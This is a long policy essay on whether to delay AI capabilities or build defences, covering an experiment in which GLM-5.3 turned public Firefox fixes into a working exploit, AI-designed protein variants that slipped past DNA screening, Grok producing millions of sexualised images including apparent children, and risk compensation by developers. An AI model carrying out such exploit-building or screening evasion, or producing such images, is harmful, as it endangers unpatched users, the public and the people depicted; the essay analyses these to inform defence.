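Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships the new version, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap between publication and release. They gave the model a Firefox version, some simple tools and the information that was public at the time, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. Without further help, the model worked out which changes repaired security flaws, chose which flaws to use and combined them into an attack.

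The result was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the experiment, reports that the attack worked on all six Firefox versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000 in computing power.

The attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Lambert points out that an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

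This makes rapid repair both more urgent and riskier. A programme like Glasswing produces many fixes, and each one gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Updating quickly makes people safer, but those who update late may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. Developers can reduce the problem by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

Software vendors have less control over when users install patches. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. At that rate, a flaw found in April and patched within two weeks could be gone from many networks by June. But nearly half of such flaws would still be unrepaired or only partly repaired when GLM-5.3 came out.

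Late software updates can leave hospitals open to attack. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack later exploited. The attack came 59 days after the patch and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run its public hospitals. A hospital cannot always switch off a machine for an update, and some medical devices cannot be updated without the manufacturer's approval. Schools and small utilities often have few or no security staff to install updates.

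In SecureWorld's *Alert*, industry commentator Gallagher argues that cheap AI hacking tools most endanger industrial controls, cameras and building systems, because their owners rarely patch them and often don't know what equipment they have. Even an organisation that updates promptly can miss a flaw. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes how the Alpine Linux project upgraded GitLab, a program for managing code, but the flaw remained in a separate component called Ruby. The project rebuilt its server after someone tried to exploit the flaw.

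Twenty weeks was enough for large software companies to find and fix many flaws, but it was too short for many hospitals, schools and utilities. These organisations can still limit the damage by separating critical systems from the rest of the network, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping backups offline. These measures work against many attacks, including ones that use flaws defenders haven't found yet.

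### How large the leap was

Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. It also explains that if older models could already do most of the same work, there was less reason to restrict the new one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from building exploits. It combines about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to tell them apart.

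The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

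The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model worked much better than earlier tools. However, experts and several AI scanners had already examined curl unusually thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. This is encouraging for defenders, since it suggests that repeated searching can remove most of the flaws that current models can detect.

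If the main advance was in building exploits, defenders outside Glasswing lost less than Anthropic's announcement implied, because they could search for flaws with models already on sale. They also had more reason to install fixes quickly, since a model that turns known flaws into attacks is most dangerous to people who have not yet patched them.

### Attacks since August

In early October 2026, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. He expected more incidents but no sudden disaster, and observed that little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October he was less confident. People were speaking of "Black October" after a series of critical vulnerability disclosures, and the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

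One of the disclosures was PHP2Shell, which affects PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers were exploiting it by 23 October, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026). Hackers linked to China used it against targets in four countries. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that they compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network linked to the US government.

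Other attacks that autumn had no clear connection to AI. Cimpanu describes a ransomware group that broke into one maritime IT company and from there reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) reports attacks on important American industrial sites.

These incidents are weak evidence about GLM-5.3. Criminals and governments carried out similar attacks before it existed, and investigators can rarely tell from an exploit which tool helped to write it. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous too, because successful defensive searching would also produce one. Better signs of harm from AI would be a shorter time between a fix and the first attack on the flaw it corrects, or a rise in the number of victims that exceeds the earlier trend.

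Laboratory results don't settle the matter either, because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems, but it had not yet tested models on networks with active monitoring and people responding to the attack.

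Patching will also not stop every kind of harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use modified open models for long-running romance and investment scams as well as for finding flaws. He argues that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. The useful defences against a scam are a bank that questions an unusual transfer and a victim who recognises the approach. One of Glasswing's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

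### Biological weapons

Defences against biological attacks take longer to build, and a successful attack could kill far more people. Toner lists four kinds of preparation: screening access to materials such as made-to-order DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs.

Companies that make DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Developers can improve this screening fairly quickly. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The screening programs missed many of them. After developers improved the programs, they caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. These judgements were based on computer predictions,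 and the variants were not made.

Getting every company to screen its orders well is harder than improving the screening software. Members of the main industry group for screening say they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but a customer can go to a company that screens poorly or not at all. In a test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a virus would have taken considerable skill. In 2024 the United States adopted screening rules for buyers with federal funding. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the officials missed the deadline.

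Disease surveillance aims to detect an outbreak before hospitals fill up, but early detection saves lives only if people can act on the warning. The American wastewater programme covers less than half the population and mostly tests for known germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more and requires finding a few fragments of a new virus in an enormous amount of harmless material.

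Protective equipment is useful immediately. A good respirator works against almost any airborne germ, so governments can buy respirators years ahead without knowing what the threat will be. The difficulty is paying for and replacing stock that may never be used. In March 2020, the US stockpile held about 1% of the respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later, in December. A year after that, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An international coalition now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Work on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses could start before an attack. mRNA is one fast method of developing vaccines,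 but in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

The urgency of this work depends partly on how much AI helps people without training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the process of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

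This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people succeeded that even twice as many completions in the AI group would probably not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

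The result may not hold for models released since then, which contain more knowledge and may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, though a lack of practical skill could still limit novices. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who already have that skill and may need help with a different part of the work. Only similar trials with newer models can show whether practical skill still limits novices, and they would have to be larger to detect a modest effect.

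Toner thought the biological buffer had already begun when OpenAI warned about novices in February 2025. The trial suggests that it had not ended for novices by that summer. Governments do not know how much of the buffer remains, because no one has measured the lag for biology as carefully as AISI has for cybersecurity.

### Sexual deepfakes and abuse images

The ability to make sexual deepfakes spread years ago, so it is too late to prepare defences in advance. Free, downloadable image models can turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual one, and offenders also use such models to make images of child abuse.

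The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. More careful searching could explain some of the increase, but hardly all. Counts of reports from technology companies are less reliable. The American clearing house for such reports received 485,000 related to AI in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Most came from Amazon, which had been checking AI training data for known abuse images, so the total does not measure how many new images people were making.

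In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

An earlier experiment suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference. Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. American copyright law gave X a reason to act quickly, which its own nudity policy did not. The experiment covered only one platform and predates the new Act, so it can't show how well platforms now comply.

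Takedown also has limits that faster compliance would not remove. The victim usually has to find the image first, and others may have saved it or shared it in private messages. Platforms can use a digital fingerprint of a known image to block further copies, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. Software for detecting new abuse images makes mistakes, so people have to review many of its decisions.

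Criminal law reaches offenders more directly. Britain made it an offence in early 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it. South Korean police arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers. The arrests show that police can identify offenders, but not that the law deters others. For teenagers who act on impulse, the lack of an easy tool may be a stronger deterrent than the threat of prison.

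The importance of easy access became clear in the last days of 2025, when users of X began asking its AI system, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. After a public outcry and action by several governments, X restricted the feature.

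Image models with this ability had been available to download for years, but Grok made the ability quick to use and put it beside millions of photographs and a large audience. Restricting the easiest route can prevent harm even after a capability has spread, because many people who would press a button will not install and run a model themselves.

App stores could provide similar friction, but they have enforced their rules poorly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photographs. People had downloaded the apps about 705 million times in total, though many of the apps also had harmless uses. Apple removed 28 of them after the group contacted the company.

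### Speed, cost and repair

| | Software flaws | Biological attacks | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | About 20 weeks at the level of Mythos Preview | Open since about early 2025, length unknown | Closed |
| Time to respond | Weeks to write a patch, months or years to reach slow users | Months to improve screening, about 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccine | 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request |
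| Who pays | Software makers, volunteers and every organisation that installs updates | Mostly governments, with DNA companies paying for screening | Platforms, police and victims |
| Whether harm can be undone | Systems often, stolen data and deaths never | Deaths never, and an epidemic may be hard to stop | Platforms can remove copies, but rarely all of them |

The people who could most easily reduce the harm often gain little from doing so. A volunteer who repairs a widely used open-source program protects companies that pay him nothing. A DNA company that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that does not, while everyone benefits if it prevents an attack. An app store earns commission on purchases in an undressing app. Funding maintainers, or requiring every DNA company by law to screen, would change these incentives more reliably than appealing to people to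 prepare.

Defenders can also learn from software attacks and deepfakes as they happen. Each incident exposes a weakness, and a repair or a new rule can protect later potential victims. A pandemic offers much less opportunity to learn by trial and error because the first failure could kill millions of people, so respirators have to be stockpiled before one starts.

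## Who might take more risk when AI's harms are reduced

Clean syringes and naloxone protect the person who takes the risk, while a hospital's defences against an AI-assisted attack protect patients and staff from the attacker. The usual argument against needle exchange, that protection encourages people to take more risk, therefore doesn't apply to people who use AI to attack. It may still apply to the people AI safeguards protect, and to those who can shift the harm from their risks onto others.

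Some of the opposition to needle exchange has no counterpart in AI. According to *Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy*, many people seem to feel that drug users deserve the consequences of their choices, and that protecting them rewards bad behaviour. Few people would feel that way about a patient whose operation was delayed by a hacker.

### Why defences discourage attackers

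In the two-party formula, a defence lowers the harm to others and leaves the hacker's own risk unchanged. It does change what he can expect to gain. Suppose an attack works with probability q, earns him G if it works, and costs him c in time, tools and the risk of prison. It is worth trying only if

qG > c

If an attack costs $500, works 5% of the time and earns $20,000 when it works, the attacker can expect to earn $1,000, twice what he spends. If better defences cut the success rate to 2%, he can expect only $400 and loses money on average. Bernardi and colleagues point out that military strategists call this deterrence by denial. Deterrence adds to the direct benefit of the defence. If the fall from 5% to 2% also makes a quarter of attackers give up, total harm falls by 70% instead of 60%.

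Defences can still lead to more attacks. An AI-written phishing message costs almost nothing to send, so a criminal who needs a certain income may respond to a lower success rate by sending more of them. He would have to send two and a half times as many to make up for a 60% fall in the success rate. Other attackers will move to weaker targets, so defences at rich hospitals may lead to more attacks on poor ones. Neither response is moral hazard, since nobody has protected these criminals from the risks they take.

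### Users who trust a safeguarded model

A woman is deciding whether to let an AI agent read her email and pay her bills, and the developer advertises that the agent resists hijacking. All four of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation hold: she knows about the protection, it makes the agent seem less dangerous, she can save time by using the agent, and nobody stops her from handing over her passwords. An employee may have less freedom, because an IT department can limit what an agent can open.

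Most of the harm from a mistake would fall on her, so the simple break-even calculation applies. If the safeguard removes 90% of the danger per task, her total risk rises only if she delegates more than ten times as many tasks. That is more plausible than driving ten times as far, because an agent can take on more work without using more of her time. But she would also get ten times as much work done, so a rise in total accidents would not by itself mean the safeguard was a bad idea.

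Users may also overestimate how much protection they have. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave some participants an AI model to help with programming tasks. Those participants wrote less secure code than people working without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study measured misplaced confidence in an early model, not how people respond to safeguards. Measuring that would require telling people about different safeguards and recording what they then delegate to the AI.

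When an organisation trusts a model too much, more of the harm falls on other people. Bernardi and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems seem so efficient that institutions let them make increasingly important decisions. Those decisions become hard for people to check, so the institutions use other AI systems to audit them. If a court or hospital does this, the mistakes harm defendants or patients. No malicious user is involved, so defences against attackers would not help.

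### Developers who release sooner

Developers have the clearest reason to respond to safeguards by taking more risk. They know which safeguards they have, they can earn money from releasing a model, and few laws stop them. If the model helps someone commit a crime, the victims bear most of the harm.

Safeguards already affect who gets access to a model, which is why Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 more widely than Mythos 5.2. The safeguards are meant to allow wider release, so increased use is expected. If they allow a developer to open a model to a thousand times as many people, they must remove 99.9% of the harm per user to keep total harm from rising, and more than that if the original users were carefully chosen. The developer can weigh the benefits to the additional users against any added harm.

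*Notes on risk compensation* suggests an earlier example. Training models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous ones. The post leaves the size of the effect open but uses a simple model to show what determines it.

In the model, a developer chooses how much capability C to release, after other people have done an amount S of safety research. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, a world without AI is worth k, and a successful release is worth C + k. One form of the model makes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe exp(−C/S). The developer then chooses C to maximise

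exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The developer's best choice is to release C = S − k units of capability, or none if S is less than k. Once S exceeds k, each extra unit of safety research therefore leads the developer to release one more unit of capability. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then exp(−1 + k/S), which falls as S rises if k is positive. If the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance stays at 37% however much safety research other people do.

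This result assumes that the developer can always gain from more capability. In the next table, k is 1 and the developer gains nothing from raising C above 3.

| Safety research by others (S) | Capability released (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety research makes a technology safe enough to use, which leads to accidents that would not otherwise have happened. Once the developer has no reason to take further risks, more research makes everyone safer. Aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly, so later improvements made each flight much safer. Stock-car racers, by contrast, can win by driving slightly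 faster, and studies have found that they offset safety improvements especially strongly by taking more risk.

### When competition uses up a safety gain

AI companies are also in a race. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors modelled how competition affects the benefits of safety research, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the result. Companies face a trade-off between safety and performance, and a breakthrough in safety research lets them build an equally capable system with less risk, or a more capable one with the same risk. A company that uses the breakthrough only to reduce risk may lose to rivals that also use it to improve performance. Competition can therefore leave systems as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

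However, a safety gain does lower risk for a company at the model's performance boundary, where more capability is prohibitively expensive, because the company can't turn the gain into more performance. Careless companies may already be at this boundary, since they haven't limited performance for the sake of safety. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety. If they are already fairly cautious, a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk, and only a large one is sure to help.

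Anthropic seems to be the cautious kind of company in this model. On 30 November 2026 it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a company will presumably release its models once the safeguards are good enough, so better safeguards would bring forward the release of more capable models, as the theory predicts. But the pause shows that a leading company can give up sales when it thinks its safeguards are inadequate.

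Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety gain can even increase total risk in the model, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires very restrictive assumptions. The model leaves out safety research that makes greater performance possible, which leads even a company at the boundary to compensate to some extent. It also assumes every company is free to choose its level of risk, which regulation could change.

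In other models of AI races, too, lower risk can encourage competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms that share the danger of a disaster can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a company much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one only somewhat more careful can make safety worse.

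An experiment with human players gives some reason to doubt that developers would take more risk if AI became safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. If executives behave like this, making AI safer would lead them to take little extra risk, because they weren't paying much attention to the risk before. Companies that fell behind would neglect safety either way. But the players weren't running real companies and couldn't cause a real disaster.

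### Marginal risk as a ratchet

A developer also has to decide what to compare a new model with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which Stanford CRFM's summary of their work defines as how much the models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or existing technology. This comparison stops people from blaming a new model for dangers that already existed. If criminals can already get equally good phishing messages elsewhere, withholding one more model that writes them prevents little harm.

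It can also help to decide how much testing a release needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and simpler checks for models well below them.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the previous one, the total is 2.6 times the original after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty.

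Withdrawing a dangerous closed model can lower the baseline for the next release, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so any risk it adds to the baseline is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk before measuring small increases, so that they can't add up without limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning about successive open releases.

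Marginal risk is still a useful measure despite this problem. A developer can use it to judge whether withholding one model would prevent much harm, but not whether the total risk is acceptable. Developers need to know both, and OpenAI tried to assess both when it tested gpt-oss.

Better defences can also lead a developer that follows this rule to release models it would otherwise have withheld. The 2025 report points out that resilience can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Releasing them is reasonable if the defences work. But if the developer counts a software fix as protection before hospitals have installed it, the release will come too early.

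### What company policies say about rivals

Some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 published safety frameworks and found that at least six compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic has since changed its policy.

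| Company and date of policy | How a rival's model can matter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta, February 2025 | Sets its critical threshold at harm that would not occur without this particular model |
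| Microsoft, February 2025 | Compares the help a model gives with existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Compares it with public research and existing tools, which might include other models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Promises its own measures whatever rivals do, but not the stricter ones it recommends for the industry |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In May 2026, the company still described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting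 the framework after one of its models came close to a critical level of hacking ability. The rewrite could change or remove the clause.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can meet such conditions, because companies struggle to measure the abilities of their own models and know less about a rival's. Even an accurate comparison may not show that weaker safeguards are harmless. A criminal may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to use, or may get better results by combining the two. Accidents are a larger problem, since bad medical advice does more harm when more people receive it. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

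Liability could discourage companies from following a careless rival. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five owners responsible. A developer that knew about a danger and then weakened its safeguards would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

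In its earlier policy, Anthropic also said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that clause with a list of measures the company intends to take whatever its rivals do, and a stricter list it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it promises to match them. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one.

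Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". The post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else releases one first. A supporter replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about these limits to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

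These clauses allow a company to do less because a rival's model has made its own restraint seem pointless. That can happen even if nobody has built any defences, so the clauses don't show that protection makes developers careless. The wording of the policies is on record, but their effect on decisions mostly has to be inferred. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet paused development for safety while others went ahead without strong protections. Its own pause in November covers general release, not development, so it only partly tests the argument.

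### Organisations that expect help

Insurance against cyberattacks can create moral hazard in the original sense. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $4 million. A security measure costing $150,000 a year would halve that chance, reducing the hospital's expected losses by $200,000 a year. If an insurer pays 80% of the loss, the measure reduces the hospital's own expected losses by only $40,000 a year, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy it.

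The insurer would save the other $160,000, so it has a reason to insist on the measure or lower premiums for hospitals that adopt it. In Hedlund's terms, this reduces the hospital's control and motivation. Insurance can therefore improve security if insurers check what their customers do. But neither calculation includes harm to patients, unless the law makes the hospital pay for it.

A free rescue is more likely than insurance to encourage risk-taking, because it usually comes without an inspection or a premium. After a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the carmaker and its suppliers. The guarantee helped many people who had no say in the company's security. It may also have led other large firms to expect similar help, but one rescue isn't enough to show that any firm spent less on security because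 of it.

Companies that get help finding software flaws could also take more risk if they stop looking for flaws themselves. This seems less worrying when the help removes a flaw than when it only pays for the damage. A company that relies on Project Glasswing to find its bugs still has a safer product after fixing them, though it may be slower to find the next ones.

### Governments that rely on adaptation

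A government might relax its restrictions on AI because it believes hospitals, banks and laboratories are now well protected. Hedlund's conditions could easily hold. Ministers hear about new defences, the danger seems smaller, industry wants fewer rules, and the government is free to change them. However, this account lacks evidence that governments behave this way.

The closest experiments come from climate policy, where some campaigners feared that talking about adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions. *Does Learning about Climate Change Adaptation Change Support for Mitigation?* (Carrico et al., 2015) found little sign of this among people who read about adaptation.

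Solar geoengineering raises the same fear more strongly, because it is meant to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, told some of more than 650 participants about a plan to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. All participants could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions, and those who had learned about the plan spent more, apparently because they saw it as a threat.

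Raimi and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that support for cutting emissions fell when they presented geoengineering as a major solution or as disastrous, but not when they presented it as a small part of the answer. This suggests that AI defences are more likely to weaken support for restrictions if officials present the defences as sufficient.

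Fear of moral hazard can also do harm. In the experiment reported in *Anticipating Moral Hazard Undermines Climate Mitigation in an Experimental Geoengineering Game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), one player decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to preventing a disaster. The others kept contributing when geoengineering was available, but the first player expected them to stop and so tended not to use it. A government that withheld defences against AI misuse for fear of encouraging carelessness could make the same mistake.

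These results are only indirect evidence about AI policy. The participants were ordinary people with little to gain from weaker climate rules, while governments and AI companies may gain a lot from weaker AI rules. A similar experiment could test how reading about better defences affects officials' support for AI restrictions.

Rivalry between governments may matter more than public opinion. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Making the technology safer can lead them to deploy riskier versions until they reach a performance boundary, as companies do. Beyond that level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach the boundary sooner because they are more willing to deploy the riskiest version from the start.

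### When prevention breeds complacency

Restrictions can make people careless too. A government that bans dangerous models may put off paying for defences, because the ban is easy to see and makes an attack seem less likely, defences are expensive, and the government is free to delay. The same four conditions could lead a government to relax restrictions after investing in defences.

The same break-even calculation applies when a restriction leads people to neglect their defences. If the restriction lowers the chance of a breach by a fraction r, and neglect raises the damage from a breach by a fraction g, expected harm rises if g is greater than r / (1 − r). A restriction that halves the chance of a breach still reduces expected harm unless neglect at least doubles the damage. But a restriction on a fixed capability may only delay its spread, and so do little to lower the chance of a breach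 over ten years. If it lowers that chance by 5%, neglect that makes a breach 6% more damaging would cancel the benefit.

Flood control is an example of prevention that leads people to take more risk. A levee stops frequent small floods, so people build more homes behind it. When a rare flood breaks through, it can destroy far more than it would have without the levee. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because the additional homes are also a benefit of the levee, while a country that leaves its hospitals undefended gains little except the money it saves.

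In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments may prefer restrictions to defences. Building defences requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Restrictions are also morally satisfying, because they put the burden on the companies that create the danger.

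Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that wide access can strengthen defences. Automated tools that anyone can download have long been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Defenders used these tools to repair their own programs, which they knew better than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, including a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. This history shows that defenders can catch up, but the damage before they do could still be serious.

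Their explanation for weak defences also gives some reason to doubt that complacency is the cause. If the American government neglects resilience because it struggles to pass laws and coordinate its agencies, lifting restrictions on AI would not solve that problem, and the defences might be just as weak. Showing that restrictions cause neglect would require evidence that spending or preparation fell after a restriction began, or rose less than in similar places without one.

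In the best-documented AI case, a restriction came with more defensive work rather than less, at least among the organisations Anthropic chose, because Anthropic set up Project Glasswing at the same time as it restricted Mythos Preview. Some hospitals and utilities outside the programme may have delayed their own preparations because the restriction seemed secure, but Anthropic's figures cover flaws and repairs, not what those organisations decided.

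## Choosing between delay and defence

Six quantities largely determine whether to delay the spread of an AI capability, build defences against it, or do both:

- L, the months until the capability is widely available
- D, the months it takes to build defences
- h, the expected harm in each month that the capability is available and the defences are not
- the worst single event, and whether anyone could undo it
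- u, the benefits people lose in each month of restriction
- c, the months by which defences slip for each month of delay

If work on defences starts when the capability first appears, society is exposed for D − L months.

### A worked example

A hypothetical capability does $1 billion of damage a month once it has spread, until defences are ready. If it takes six months to spread and the defences take 18 months, it does $12 billion of damage in the 12 months between. Either delaying the spread by four months or finishing the defences four months sooner would save $4 billion.

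The two savings are equal only if the delay doesn't slow the defences. Delay might slow them because governments feel less urgency or defenders can't get the tools they need. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). If each month of delay sets the defences back by half a month, then with a four-month delay the capability spreads in month 10 and the defences are ready in month 20. That leaves ten months of exposure, so the saving falls to $2 billion.

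More generally, a delay is worthwhile as long as

(1 − c)h > u

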